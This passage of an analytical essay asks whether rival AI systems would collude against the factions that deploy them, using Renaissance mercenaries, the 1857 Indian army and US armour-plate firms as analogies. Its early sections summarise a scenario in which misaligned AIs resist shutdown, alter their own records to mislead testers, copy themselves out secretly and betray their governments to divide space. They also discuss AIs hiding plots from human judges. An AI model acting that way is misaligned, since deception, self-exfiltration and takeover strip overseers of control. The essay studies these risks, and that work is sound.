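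Davidson mainly argued that humans can make promises through legal institutions they intend to preserve, whereas AIs plotting a takeover are already lying and breaking the law, so they have less reason to trust each other. He compared these AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises than on arrangements that left each with some power after the takeover. Davidson answered that humans could use such arrangements as well as the law, though he accepted that AIs might be more willing to use them. Finnveden replied that a few people acting without a government would struggle to give an AI rights that nobody could later revoke, or weapons to punish a broken promise.

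Even a government's promise may not last. *AI Rights for Human Safety* treats trade between humans and AIs as a source of peace, but one of its authors conceded in a later discussion that such trade might eventually stop benefiting both sides. Keeping the bargain would then leave one side worse off.

They also disagreed about whether humans would make an adequate offer. Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely, even if a large offer would prevent a takeover. He expected developers to keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stopped mishandling their own deals. Davidson agreed that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals and that humans might not, but he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without the rest of humanity, and that some AIs would be satisfied with a small share. Finnveden agreed, and suggested that a large bitcoin wallet might be enough for such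 an AI. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about AIs that always want more.

An offer to an informant also requires someone to judge the accusation. Finnveden thought that humans would eventually be unable to tell which AIs were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson asked whether AIs could debate the question in front of a human judge. Finnveden replied that humans might be unable to check the deciding facts, and that an AI could hide a flaw in an argument too complicated to follow. Davidson thought there might still be simple evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself off its developer's computers. An AI that feared exposure would have to stick to plots too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, which would limit its options. Finnveden's last reply didn't address this point.

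A related exchange concerned AIs that quietly failed to build the defences humans needed. Davidson suggested having human experts list promising defences themselves, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would persuade enough people. He noted that OpenAI neglects many possible reforms to its own governance without the public concluding that it has bad intentions. After Finnveden objected to the comparison, Kokotajlo agreed that the outcome would be different if everyone at the company already distrusted its AI.

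Kokotajlo asked Buterin and Davidson to write scenarios in which their approach worked. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the defences and when.

### Three AIs divide space

Writing a scenario tests whether someone can tell a story in detail without an obvious gap, but the scenario is much weaker evidence of how likely the story is. If it has ten independent steps that are each 80 percent likely, all ten will happen only about 11 percent of the time, although other steps might lead to the same ending.

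AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions of *AI 2027*. The leading American company, OpenBrain, now has two rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China, the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned. Alone, each would probably end up powerless against the United States, so they combine into one system made of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. Each would betray the other if it could seize power by itself, but neither can yet.

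Meanwhile, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI of a rival company, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly reports that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it is probably misaligned. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but only after they have made Deep-1 much more capable. DeepCent, the Chinese developer, renames the improved AI Deep-2.

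Agent-4 has already copied itself elsewhere. It publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. The United States and China could each shut Agent-4 down and still have another AI. Countries without one are afraid of being left behind. Agent-4 tells their leaders that it can bring them up to the level of the United States, and that they can switch it off whenever they like.

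In a competing offer, the United States sets aside 15 percent of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4, and gives them access to Elara-3. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they would still depend on Washington, whereas they can run Agent-4 on their own computers. The two AIs are therefore not interchangeable, and Agent-4 keeps much of its leverage despite a capable competitor. It also creates demand for its services by helping criminals and then offering governments protection against crime.

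Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons in several countries but put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. They also expect to fall behind as the United States improves Elara-3. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre fails to start a wider war, they propose a settlement to Elara-3. Deep-2 would get 50 percent of space and Agent-4 would get 25 percent. Elara-3 would keep Earth and look after the remaining 25 percent of space for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 would get twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

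This settlement is generous to two AIs that would probably lose a war. If the American side accepted the 10 percent estimate and cared only about its expected share of space, it would accept 25 percent only if winning would leave it with less than about 28 percent. Elara-3 accepts because war would kill many people and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller, certain share to a gamble. A comment on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* argues more generally that rational parties usually do worse by fighting than by trading, if they are well informed and can negotiate.

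Enforcing the settlement is harder than agreeing on it. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Until enough suitable chips exist, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. The public sees this as an arms control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell the governments they work with. The Chinese government learns too late that its own AI has betrayed it, and later falls.

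In this story, the AIs differ in their loyalty to humans. The two misaligned AIs betray the people who rely on them. The aligned one bargains for its own side, but humans still lose three-quarters of space.

The AI Futures Project's contributors have doubts about the story. Kokotajlo calls the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The main author thinks the settlement could about as plausibly have collapsed, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model. He is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy.

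In the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain slows down, an American AI and a misaligned Chinese one also make a deal and use Consensus-1 to enforce it. But only two AIs are part of it because Agent-4 accepts its shutdown, which Kokotajlo now considers a flaw in the scenario. The 2026 scenario's main author was surprised that the endings were so similar. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both had problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity reveals something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. Since he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked with some of the same people, the similarity adds little evidence that such a deal is likely.

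## Mercenary captains in Renaissance Italy

Italian history offers some real cases that bear on whether rival suppliers would side with each other or with the people who hired them, which invented scenarios can't settle. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, Florence, Milan, Venice, the papacy and many smaller states fought each other largely with hired soldiers. The condottieri, the captains who raised and led these soldiers, could sometimes decide a war. There were many captains and several employers, so both captains and employers could look elsewhere for better terms. Critics still accused opposing captains of going easy on each other so that the wars, and their pay, would continue.

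### The market for captains

The name condottiere comes from condotta, the contract between a captain and his employer. Storti (2023), in *Accoppiamenti giudiziosi*, describes a "market of war" in which a condotta could cover anything from one horseman with his attendants to a company able to fight on its own. *Mercenaries in 14th-century Europe* explains that Italian cities commonly handed whole campaigns to such companies, while monarchies like France put mercenaries under royal commanders. An Italian captain therefore had more say over how a war went than a mercenary captain serving a monarchy.

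Florence set its terms for hiring soldiers in a military code of 1337, which *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (Caferro, 2017) describes. Contracts ran for four to six months, and longer service needed special approval. Soldiers received their pay at the start of each month. Two days later, officials inspected their horses and equipment and deducted fines for anything that fell short. Foreign soldiers also had to find a guarantor in case they cheated the city. Many contracts included a clause, the menda, that compensated soldiers for horses lost or injured in service. By the fifteenth century, a captain's contract, or condotta, often had a fixed term followed by a period for which the employer could choose to keep him on. Some contracts also barred him from fighting his former employer for a time after he left.

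Caferro argues that Florence's short contracts let officials get rid of poor soldiers while rehiring good ones. Historians used to see these contracts as a sign of a badly organised army. Of the 40 mercenary captains who served Florence against Milan in 1351, 55 percent had worked for the city before. In 1376, 73 percent of 45 captains had. A captain who expected to be rehired had future income to lose by behaving badly, but that didn't always keep him loyal. The German captain Gottfried Roher worked for Florence for twenty years on six-month contracts, then joined a roving company that extorted a large bribe from the city.

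The supply of soldiers grew after 1360, when a truce between England and France left many without work. The White Company, made up mostly of Englishmen, reached Italy in 1361 and was soon fighting for Pisa against Florence. By 1364 its new leader, John Hawkwood, had brought the Pisan army to the walls of Florence. The Florentines saved themselves by bribing the English company and a German one, though Hawkwood refused the money. Five years later he commanded Milan's army, and Florence tried to hire him away, but he and most of his men declined. Florence hired other foreign soldiers instead and lost the next battle.

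Employers could replace a captain, but not always with one as good. The best captains could also play employers against each other, and no captain could lead two opposing armies at once. We would therefore expect competition to have only a limited effect on what captains charged, as with AIs that can each serve only one faction.

It is harder to judge whether competition lowered the pay of ordinary captains, partly because wages were only some of what they received. Caferro's *Alternate currencies, paper instruments and warfare in Trecento Italy* reports that Lucca owed the captain Alberigo da Barbiano 4,400 florins in 1383 and paid 400 of it in woollen cloth. Soldiers also lived on plunder, whose value is hard to estimate. To test the effect of competition, we would have to compare total earnings in years when captains were plentiful and years when they were scarce, which we can't do from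 individual deals with famous captains.

### Machiavelli's accusation

The best-known critic of the condottieri was Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who had organised a citizen militia. In chapter 12 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he argues that both incompetent and capable captains harm their employers. An incompetent captain loses the war, and a capable one seeks power for himself, either by oppressing his employer or by attacking people the employer wanted to leave alone.

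Machiavelli then accuses captains in general of devising rules of war to avoid effort and danger. He says they took prisoners instead of killing, and released them without ransom. They did not fight in winter or attack towns at night, and the soldiers inside the towns did not attack their camps at night. He also accuses captains of running down the reputation of infantry to increase their own, until an army of 20,000 might include fewer than 2,000 foot soldiers.

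If this is true, soldiers on both sides followed a custom that benefited them and harmed their employers. This would be tacit collusion even if the captains never discussed it.

Machiavelli's *History of Florence* reports three battles in which almost nobody died. At Zagonara in 1424, he writes, a famous defeat killed only three men, who fell from their horses and drowned in mud. At Anghiari in 1440, four hours of fighting killed one man, who fell from his horse and was trampled. At Molinella in 1467, the armies fought for half a day and nobody died.

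Other accounts of these battles are much bloodier. Strange History (2014), a history blog, cites evidence that about 900 men died at Anghiari, and contemporary reports of slaughter at Zagonara, though it accepts that Italian battles were less deadly than Crécy or Agincourt. The figure of 900 may be rough, but it would have to be wildly wrong for Machiavelli's count of one death to be right. Albright (2015), reviewing Michael Mallett's *Mercenaries and their Masters* (1974), the standard modern history, concludes that the book shows that Machiavelli clearly exaggerated how bloodless the battles were. Many captains died violently, some of them shot while attacking besieged towns. Machiavelli also had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted citizens to replace mercenaries.

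Even low casualties wouldn't prove collusion. A captain's trained men and horses were his livelihood, which gave him reason to avoid a risky battle whatever the enemy captain did. The menda clause reduced this problem by making the employer pay for lost horses, but it couldn't replace experienced men. Wars could also be slow for reasons unrelated to mercenaries. Caferro finds that Florence mostly fought sieges, which suited Tuscany's hills and were usually tedious. Sieges also needed infantry, which remained essential to Florentine armies in the fourteenth century.

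Some opposing captains knew each other well. Muzio Attendolo, who founded the Sforza family's fortunes, and his later rival Braccio da Montone had both served under Alberigo da Barbiano, according to Storti. Their shared training might have helped them cooperate, but Machiavelli uses the two as an example of rivalry protecting an employer, which he attributes to luck. Sforza always had Braccio's followers against him, he writes, "so they watched each other", and Florence had less to fear from either.

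### Carmagnola and Vitelli

Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, commanded armies for Filippo Maria Visconti, the duke of Milan, before falling out with him and joining Venice. In 1427 he beat the Milanese at Maclodio but didn't follow up the victory. *Francesco Bussone Count of Carmagnola* reports that Venice then raised his pay and promised him vast estates, including the lordship of Milan, to make him fight harder, while Visconti kept sending messengers who offered him great rewards to change sides. Carmagnola came to believe that the fate of both depended on him, and his campaign remained slow. In 1432 the Venetians invited him to the city to discuss future operations, arrested him when he arrived and beheaded him on 5 May.

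There is fairly strong evidence that Carmagnola listened to both sides, but weaker evidence that he had agreed to betray Venice. *Francesco da Bussone detto il Carmagnola*, a short Italian biography, accepts that the Venetians had gathered sufficient proof, but says only that he "seems" to have wanted to return to Visconti. It also calls the trial summary. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Carmagnola, Francesco Bussone da* (2025) traces the suspicion to his indecisive conduct of the war, which could equally have come from caution or from a wish to keep both offers open.

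In Machiavelli's account, Venice had a reason to kill Carmagnola even if he wasn't a traitor. The Venetians knew he was an excellent commander but no longer expected him to win for them. They couldn't let him go without risking what they had already gained, so they killed him. Venice had given him better terms because he was valuable to Milan, and that value also made him too dangerous to dismiss.

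The case against Paolo Vitelli looks weaker still. Florence hired him and his brother Vitellozzo in 1498 to recover Pisa, which had rebelled against Florentine rule. Executed Today's *1499 Paolo Vitelli duplicitous commander* (2018) recounts that he captured an important gate in Pisa's walls the following year, and that the Florentines began planning for their victory. But Pisa held out, and on 1 October the Florentines beheaded him. Executed Today says the offence was dereliction of command. The encyclopedia entry *Vitelli, Vitellozzo* says that Florence accused him of treason because the war had failed.

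Those are different offences, but a failed siege could be evidence of either. The Florentines had another reason to suspect Vitelli. The entry *Vitelli, Paolo* records that he had earlier supported Pisa against Florence, with the French king's approval. But captains regularly changed employers, so past service to an enemy is weak evidence of present disloyalty.

Success might not have made Vitelli safe. Machiavelli thought that if Vitelli had taken Pisa, Florence would have had to keep him, and therefore obey him, because it could not have resisted him if he had joined its enemies. A captain who foresaw this might prefer an unfinished war to victory or defeat, even if he had no understanding with the other side.

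The executions also hurt employers. Vitellozzo escaped arrest and set out to avenge his brother. Albright reports that Florence was the least faithful of the major Italian states in dealing with mercenaries, and that its conduct created mutual mistrust. A captain who doubts his employer's promises has more reason to keep another offer open, which makes him look disloyal.

### How employers protected themselves

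Employers could use monthly inspections to check whether a captain had the men and horses he was charging for, but not whether he was trying to win. So they also tried to limit the damage if he wasn't.

One method was to divide the army. After losing to Hawkwood's forces in 1369, Florence rebuilt its cavalry around three German captains with at least 170 lances each (a lance was a group of three mounted men). By its next major war, five years later, it relied mostly on small contingents because the desertion of a large one could cripple the army. Florence also kept infantry from its own territory and hired rural lords. But a divided army is harder to command. When Florence lost to Pisa in 1341, the chronicler Giovanni Villani complained that the captain general had too many knights who did not listen to him.

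Venice and Milan preferred longer contracts and began to keep some captains on retainer in peacetime. These captains had a steady income to lose, and their employers didn't have to find an army after a war had started.

Employers could also use land to bind captains to them. In 1431 Filippo Maria Visconti made a grandson of Alberigo da Barbiano lord of Belgioioso, as part of an effort to bind as many companies as possible to himself. An estate inside the employer's territory served as security, because the employer could confiscate it if the captain left. But many grants were simply a way to pay captains without cash. The papacy gave Hawkwood the towns of Cotignola and Bagnacavallo in the 1370s when it was short of coin, and Caferro considers fourteenth-century grants of this kind improvised payments.

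Cities also needed protection from companies without an employer. In 1379 Siena, a frequent target, gave one band about 2,400 bushels of grain and horses worth 2,000 florins. Paying a company to leave may only send it to a neighbour, who then has the same reason to pay. Cities could avoid this by resisting together. They formed leagues called taglie, in which each member contributed a share of the troops for a joint army against outside threats. Caferro says it is difficult to find a year in this period when Florence did not belong to one. Membership didn't always spare a city from paying. Florence, for example, still paid bribes in 1364.

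None of these methods saved Milan from Francesco Sforza, the son of Muzio Attendolo. When Filippo Maria Visconti died in 1447, the Milanese set up a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. He defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448, then allied with them against Milan and became its duke in 1450. His marriage to Visconti's daughter gave him a claim to the title.

Sforza certainly betrayed his employer, but he did so by making a deal with the enemy state rather than with an opposing captain. The companies that took Florentine money in 1364 also dealt with the other side's government, as did Carmagnola, if he was guilty. Evidence that opposing captains had allied with each other would include a pact between them, secret payments, or orders to let an enemy escape in return for a similar favour. Machiavelli instead describes a pattern of behaviour, which he exaggerates. His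 charge of collusion remains unproven, although some customs that protected soldiers on both sides may well have existed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The market for captains was less competitive than a market for AI could be, because an AI with enough computing power can serve both sides at once. Copies of one misaligned model could also end up working for both factions, a danger the Italians did not face.

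Venice ended Carmagnola's leverage by killing him, but deleting one copy of an AI may leave others running. Unlike Venice, a developer can stage many bribe offers to see how an AI responds, although a capable AI might recognise the test.

Most Italian wars left both employers in existence, so a captain could expect more work and had reason to protect his reputation and avoid ending the fighting. Those reasons are weaker for an AI in a contest that will be settled for good. It may have more reason to bargain for a share of the victory, as Sforza did, or to take power itself if it can.

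## The Indian Rebellion of 1857 and the rebuilt army

Italian captains could usually leave an employer they disliked for another, but by 1857 most of India's professional soldiers no longer could. The East India Company, the British trading company that had come to rule most of the country, had defeated or absorbed nearly every prince who might have hired them. But the Company depended heavily on these soldiers. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) gives the Company's strength that year as 232,224 Indian troops and 45,522 Europeans, about five to one.

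Most of the Company's largest army rebelled, and the Company put down the revolt with the help of other Indian troops. The British government then took over and rebuilt the army so that its soldiers would find it hard to unite in revolt again. British officials faced much the same problem as a faction that must rely on AIs it doesn't fully trust.

### Three armies

The Company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Bengal's was by far the largest, with 135,767 Indian troops and about 24,000 Europeans. Its core was 74 regiments of regular infantry, which had just under 86,000 Indian soldiers at full strength. The British called an Indian infantryman a sepoy.

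Most of Bengal's sepoys came from one part of northern India, the kingdom of Oudh and the neighbouring districts of Bihar and Benares. Soldiers returning from leave brought recruits from their villages and vouched for them. This gave the army men of known character, but it also filled the regiments with neighbours and relatives. In one battalion raised in 1814–15, 78 percent of the men were Brahmins or Rajputs, two high Hindu castes.

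Robert Clive, who won Bengal for the Company, recommended in 1765 that each battalion have equal numbers of Hindus and Muslims, so that the two groups would balance each other. The Company never did this, partly because it found too few suitable Muslims where it recruited. It began to recruit more widely before 1857, but high-caste Hindus still dominated the infantry.

The Bombay Army mixed men of different regions and castes within each regiment. According to The Spectator's *The Indian Army Report*, published in May 1859, Bombay's commander was about to copy Bengal's system when the rebellion began.

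### How the mutiny spread

Early in 1857, sepoys heard that the army was issuing cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which they would have to bite open. Cow fat was unacceptable to Hindus and pig fat to Muslims. One regiment mutinied in February and the government disbanded it. On 10 May three regiments mutinied at Meerut and headed for Delhi, where three more joined them the next day. They put themselves under the last Mughal emperor, who by then ruled little more than his palace.

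Within six weeks, mutiny or disbandment had affected 39 of Bengal's 74 regular infantry regiments, and the British had disarmed another 13. Only 11 of the 74 survived into the reorganised army. David estimates that by the end of the year about 40,000 Indian soldiers of the regular Bengal Army had mutinied and the British had disarmed or disbanded nearly 27,000. Only about 6,000 had stayed loyal.

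Some of the earliest mutinies broke out hundreds of miles apart, so they did not simply spread outwards from Meerut and Delhi, each setting off the next. The Victorian historian T. Rice Holmes believed the regiments had been writing to each other and had generally agreed to refuse the cartridges. Most of the Gwalior Contingent, a separate force that British officers led for an Indian prince, also mutinied. Its men came largely from the same region as Bengal's sepoys.

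Shared origins don't fully explain the rebellion. In the 1830s about half of Bombay's sepoys also came from northern India, yet most of the Bombay Army stayed loyal in 1857, as did the Madras Army. A different origin didn't guarantee loyalty either, since about two-thirds of the Ludhiana Regiment, a Sikh unit, mutinied at Benares. David puts more weight on conditions in the Bengal Army, including low pay, poor prospects of promotion, lax discipline and officers who hardly knew their men. The two explanations are compatible, because bad conditions gave the sepoys a reason to rebel and their ties to each other made it easier to rebel together.

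The organisers also made it hard to back out. A memoir attributed to Sitaram Pandy, a sepoy who stayed loyal, says that they first tried to implicate whole regiments, so that even reluctant men would expect no mercy. David thinks the killing of European civilians served this purpose. If X and Y did something similar while plotting against their factions, each would trust a promised reward for confessing less, so humans would do better to make their offer before the AIs had done anything unforgivable.

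The rebels were less successful at finding a better employer. The emperor's government offered sepoys 10 rupees a month, against the Company's 7, but had no treasury to pay them from. By September the troops in Delhi were threatening to plunder the city, and they received only a partial payment of one rupee each. The most powerful princes did not openly join the rebellion. Scindia, the ruler of Gwalior, kept his mutinous troops waiting for four months, until the British had gathered enough forces to retake Delhi.

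### Dependence on new allies

The British could not have besieged Delhi with European troops alone. By one estimate, their force there included about 3,000 British regulars, a combined 6,000 Punjabis, Sikhs and Gurkhas (soldiers from Nepal), and 2,200 Kashmiris. Many Punjabis had little sympathy for the mutineers because the Bengal Army had helped the Company conquer the Punjab only eight years before.

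An official report in The London Gazette of June 1859 put the Punjab forces at 58,815 men, of whom 34,000 were newly raised. The province's chief commissioner worried that success might make these soldiers feel that they were "the right arm of the British power", and he wanted to prevent this. According to the report, it was some comfort that they came from many groups, with different religions, habits and dialects.

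His worry would apply to AIs too. A faction that used X to put down a revolt by Y would then depend more on X, and X would know it. The British reduced this risk by bringing in more of their own troops, going from 43,000 European soldiers in India before the rebellion to 98,000 by its end.

### What the Peel Commission recommended

In July 1858 the government appointed a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, to advise on the future of the Indian Army. It heard 47 witnesses and reported in March 1859. The commission recommended a force of 80,000 European troops in India, 50,000 of them in Bengal. It also recommended no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal, and no more than three in Madras and Bombay. With all 80,000 Europeans in place, these limits would have allowed about 190,000 Indian troops, compared with 232,224 before the rebellion.

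The commission also wanted the artillery to be mainly European, except in places where the climate was especially hard on Europeans. The government later abolished the regular Indian artillery, keeping only a few Indian batteries, mostly for mountain warfare. It stationed one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that every major base had European troops. The overall ratio stayed at about one European to two Indians until 1914.

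The commission advised that the Indian regiments should contain different nationalities and castes, "mixed promiscuously through each regiment". The Spectator welcomed this as the Bombay system and noted that the commissioners were unanimous, but their agreement did not settle the matter.

### Mixed or separate regiments

Sir Hugh Rose, the commander-in-chief in India from 1860, called the old army's uniform make-up "one of the springs of the mutiny". He wanted no sect or caste to exceed a quarter of any regiment, except in Sikh and Gurkha units. Sir Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, preferred each regiment to recruit from its own district, so that the regiments would differ from each other. He wrote in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

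Suppose an army recruits 1,000 men from each of four groups and divides them into four equal regiments, and then an order outrages one group. If each group has its own regiment, a whole regiment may rebel under its own leaders, but the government has three others to send against it. If the groups are mixed equally, 250 men in each regiment may refuse the order. The other 750 could report or restrain them, but every regiment is affected.

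Separate regiments therefore give the government a force to use against a revolt, while mixed regiments make a revolt harder to start. Neither arrangement protects much against a grievance that all four groups share, such as low pay. Mixing may even help the men unite over it, because they already know and trust each other.

In 1862 the government compromised. Of Bengal's 48 infantry regiments, including the Gurkhas, 6 recruited from a single group and 11 from particular districts. Another 15 mixed their men throughout, with no group making up more than half. The remaining 16 drew each company (about 75 men) from a different group, so the men lived and fought mainly alongside others from their own group.

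Over the next two decades, officers of the fully mixed regiments reported that long service together was wearing away the differences between their men. Commanders normally want soldiers to feel loyal to their regiment, but here the authorities saw a greater risk that the men would combine against them. They abolished full mixing in Bengal in 1883, and Madras and Bombay followed between 1887 and 1889. By 1899 Bengal had 42 infantry regiments that each drew on a single group and 22 that kept different groups in separate companies.

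The British also moved their recruiting to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. By 1893 only nine of Bengal's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus, who had once dominated the army.

Differences between AIs may fade in the same way. Two models from different developers may start with different habits, but if they exchange messages every day or train on each other's work, they may come to understand each other better than their users understand them. A faction would then have to keep checking how independent they were. Similarity may also make collusion between AI models easier, though we can't infer how much from a nineteenth-century army.

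### How far the design kept the peace

The Indian Army had no mutiny between the end of the rebellion and 1886. David counts 20 mutinies between 1858 and 1947, half of them during the two world wars. The 15 between the 1880s and the 1930s were small. The largest involved a single regiment, and most were peaceful protests over pay, promotion or conditions. David credits the reforms with keeping them small.

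The government made many reforms at once, however, so it is hard to say which of them mattered. Besides changing the ratio of troops and the pattern of recruitment, it chose its officers more carefully, gave them more power over their men, and promoted Indian soldiers more by merit than by seniority. It also gave Indian officers more responsibility and better pay.

Separate regiments can't explain much of the calm in the first decades after the rebellion, because fully mixed ones were still common until the 1880s. Better pay can't explain the calm among ordinary sepoys either, because they earned 7 rupees a month from before the rebellion until 1895. Basic supplies took about half of that in 1848 and about two-thirds in 1875. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, which suggests that many who disliked the terms chose other work. The larger European force and its control of the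 artillery are a more plausible explanation, since they made a successful revolt unlikely however the Indian troops were grouped.

The most violent of the later mutinies took place in Singapore in 1915, when four companies of the 5th Light Infantry rose and 34 people died. The historian S. L. Menezes attributes unrest during the First World War partly to the Ottoman caliph's appeal to Muslims not to fight the Turks. That appeal could reach Muslim soldiers in any regiment, but the mutiny did not spread to the whole army.

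The Second World War was a harder test of the army's loyalty. Japan captured large numbers of Indian soldiers at Singapore, and thousands of them joined an army formed to fight British rule. Unlike the sepoys of 1857, these men had a strong power willing to back them. Most of the Indian Army still fought for Britain, but by the last years of British rule officials doubted whether it would stay loyal if there were a widespread uprising.

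### What the precautions cost

The British sometimes chose a less capable army because it seemed safer. They gave up some of the team spirit of mixed regiments and kept Indians out of most of the artillery. The governor of Madras, William Denison, opposed giving Indian officers more authority because experience of command might make them "a class of men more dangerous than useful". Rose suggested having no Indian officers. The government overruled them, but it gave no Indian a direct commission in the Bengal infantry until 1873.

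These losses may have been modest. Lord Napier, the commander-in-chief in 1875, thought the new regiments far better than the old ones, though he was judging an army he led. The harm to Indian society is harder to measure. The army sorted men by caste and religion, stopped enlisting those of the lowest castes, and gave each group reason to see the others as rivals for official favour, but several other British institutions also reinforced such divisions.

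Drexler's safeguards against collusion between AIs could have a similar drawback, since AIs that share little information and are given only narrow tasks may do worse work.

### The ruler's own force

Differences between Indian soldiers made a combined revolt harder, but Britain also had troops and guns that did not depend on those soldiers. A faction that gets all its military power from AIs has no such reserve. It can try to set one AI against another, but if both refuse to work, it has no other force to use against them.

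In the running example, a faction without an AI falls from 50 to 10 if its rival has one, so it will give up as much as 40 for help. If it keeps enough trained people and independent weapons to expect 30 without an AI, it will give up no more than 20, even to a lone AI. Such a reserve works whether the AIs are alike or different, and whether or not they collude, but the faction has to maintain it while AI takes over more of the work.

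The reserve needs to be reliable too. In 1858 and 1859, some of the Company's European soldiers protested against their transfer to the British Army. The authorities ended the protest without bloodshed, but it showed that Britain could not take even its own troops' loyalty for granted.

The sepoys also served a foreign conqueror, and many had good reason to resent it. V. D. Savarkar, an Indian nationalist, described the rebellion in 1909 as a war of independence. S. N. Sen, who wrote the Indian government's official history in 1957, rejected that description for most of the country. But he thought a mutiny was bound to come, because a sepoy's duty was to hold his own country under foreign rule. An AI that conspires against its users may have no comparable grievance. The success of British methods also does not show that they were just.

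Some people at the time thought the government should give Indians more reason to support it. The Spectator quoted Sir George Clerk, a former governor of Bombay, who said that Britain "must have the people with us" to hold so large an empire. The magazine agreed, and argued that an Indian army would still be the best defence against disorder and invasion. The nearest equivalents for AI would be to train systems that share their users' aims, or to offer misaligned ones terms they would prefer to keep.

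## Arms makers that competed and colluded

Companies that made armour plate for American warships sold a standard product and quoted the US Navy a price per ton. This makes the effect of competition easier to see than in the pay of Italian captains or Indian soldiers, whose services were not standardized. The Navy went from one supplier to two and then to three. In Bertrand's model of undercutting, the second supplier should have been enough to bring the price down to cost.

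### A second and a third armour maker

In 1887 the Navy ordered armour from the Bethlehem Iron Company at about $536 a ton, according to *Armor Plate for the Navy*, a trade association's history from 1899. The Navy soon wanted a second maker and approached Andrew Carnegie's steel firm. The firm refused at first because it didn't expect armour to be profitable, and agreed only after the president and the navy secretary pressed it. Its contract of November 1890, for 6,000 tons, set the same prices as Bethlehem's.

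American Heritage's *Armor Plate Scandal* adds that Bethlehem had run into financial trouble while building its plant. The Navy needed Carnegie to get its armour at all, so it had no leverage to seek a discount. Both firms received new contracts in 1893, and *History of Armor Plate* records that the Navy paid them about the same as before.

Midvale, another steel company, later entered the business with a lower bid. According to a news report of the time in the collection Maritime History of the Great Lakes, Carnegie and Bethlehem offered to match Midvale's price, and the navy secretary favoured dividing the contract instead of giving it all to Midvale. If the losers left the business, the Navy would depend on a single plant, and the law then prevented it from buying armour abroad or making its own.

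Dividing the order kept three suppliers in business but removed much of the reward for undercutting. Suppose the suppliers of X and Y both charge 40, and each faction splits its work equally between them at the lower of their two prices. Each supplier collects 40 in total. If Y's supplier cuts its price to 39, it wins no extra work, and both suppliers collect 39. Without the split, the same cut would have won it both factions and 78. A buyer that wants both a spare supplier and low prices must give the cheaper supplier more of the work.

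Josephus Daniels, who became navy secretary in 1913, complained that the three firms' bids seldom differed by more than a few dollars and were often "identical to a cent", according to *To Break the Armour Ring*, a 1914 newspaper article on Papers Past. The article also reports his objection that the firms had sold armour to Italy in 1911 for £79 a ton while charging their own government more. Matching bids don't prove collusion, because competing firms in Bertrand's model also end up charging the same price. The Italian sale is better evidence, though a firm with idle furnaces may accept a foreign order that covers only part of its fixed costs. Daniels also acknowledged that the British government paid even more than the American one.

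American Heritage argues that the government, as the companies' only real customer, treated them badly. Navy inspectors insisted on rigid specifications for things steelmakers couldn't control, when all that mattered was whether the plate would stop a shell. A company that had built an armour plant had few other uses for it, so the company was as exposed to hold-up as the owner of the printing press in the earlier example.

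Congress authorised a government armour plant in 1916. Daniels thought only the threat of such a plant would produce reasonable bids, according to *Origins*, a local history of the plant. Late that year, Bethlehem and Carnegie each received half the armour order for four battleships. A newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers says their prices were about the same as three years earlier, despite heavy wartime demand from Europe. The threat may have kept prices from rising, but the Navy still divided its orders equally.

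### What the companies' costs revealed

Bids alone can't show whether a price is competitive. Better evidence came from the US Senate Munitions Committee, usually called the Nye Committee after its chairman, Gerald Nye, which investigated the arms industry between 1934 and 1936. Its *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) gives Carnegie's own figures for a 1930 armour contract. Carnegie won with a bid of $560 a ton, while its two rivals bid $670 and $690. It made a profit of 57.9 percent over its costs, which were therefore about $355 a ton. By 1935 Carnegie was charging $595 a ton for the same kind of armour.

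The Carnegie official who prepared the bids said he hadn't known about this profit. He set prices by comparing them with competitors' prices. If all three companies did so, prices could have stayed well above cost without any agreement.

The companies had also coordinated directly. Records from the First World War show a Carnegie manager telling Midvale that he would quote $520 a ton for one order, which he then did. Letters also show the companies agreeing how to divide government orders, and in 1919 all three consulted each other before accepting contracts.

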